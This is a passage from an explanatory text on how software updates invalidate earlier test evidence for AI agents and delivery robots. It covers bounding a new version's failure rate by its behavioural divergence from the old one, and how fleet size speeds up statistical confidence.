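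### What an update does to earlier evidence

An update can make much of this testing obsolete, because the trials used the old version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad repair can do. In their view, the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the system for a long time without the repair causing a failure.

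Tests of the old version can still support a weaker claim about the new one if the two nearly always behave identically. If testers can show that both versions would take exactly the same actions in all but a fraction d of trials, the new version's failure rate is at most the old rate plus d. For example, if the old rate is below 0.1% and the versions differ in 1% of trials, the new rate is below 1.1%.

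This bound suits a phone agent whose developers have changed only how it handles one kind of pop-up. It is useless for a walking robot after retraining, because almost every joint command will be slightly different. The robot's old trials still show which conditions are hard, but the count of clean trials restarts at zero.

A larger fleet gathers evidence about a new version of the policy faster. If the developers update the policy every two hours, one robot that makes a delivery every three minutes completes 40 deliveries with each version. If all 40 succeed, they rule out only failure rates above 7%. A thousand robots complete 40,000 deliveries in the same time, which rule out rates above 0.0075% if all succeed and are independent. But by the time the developers have this evidence, customers have used that version for two hours and the next update is due.
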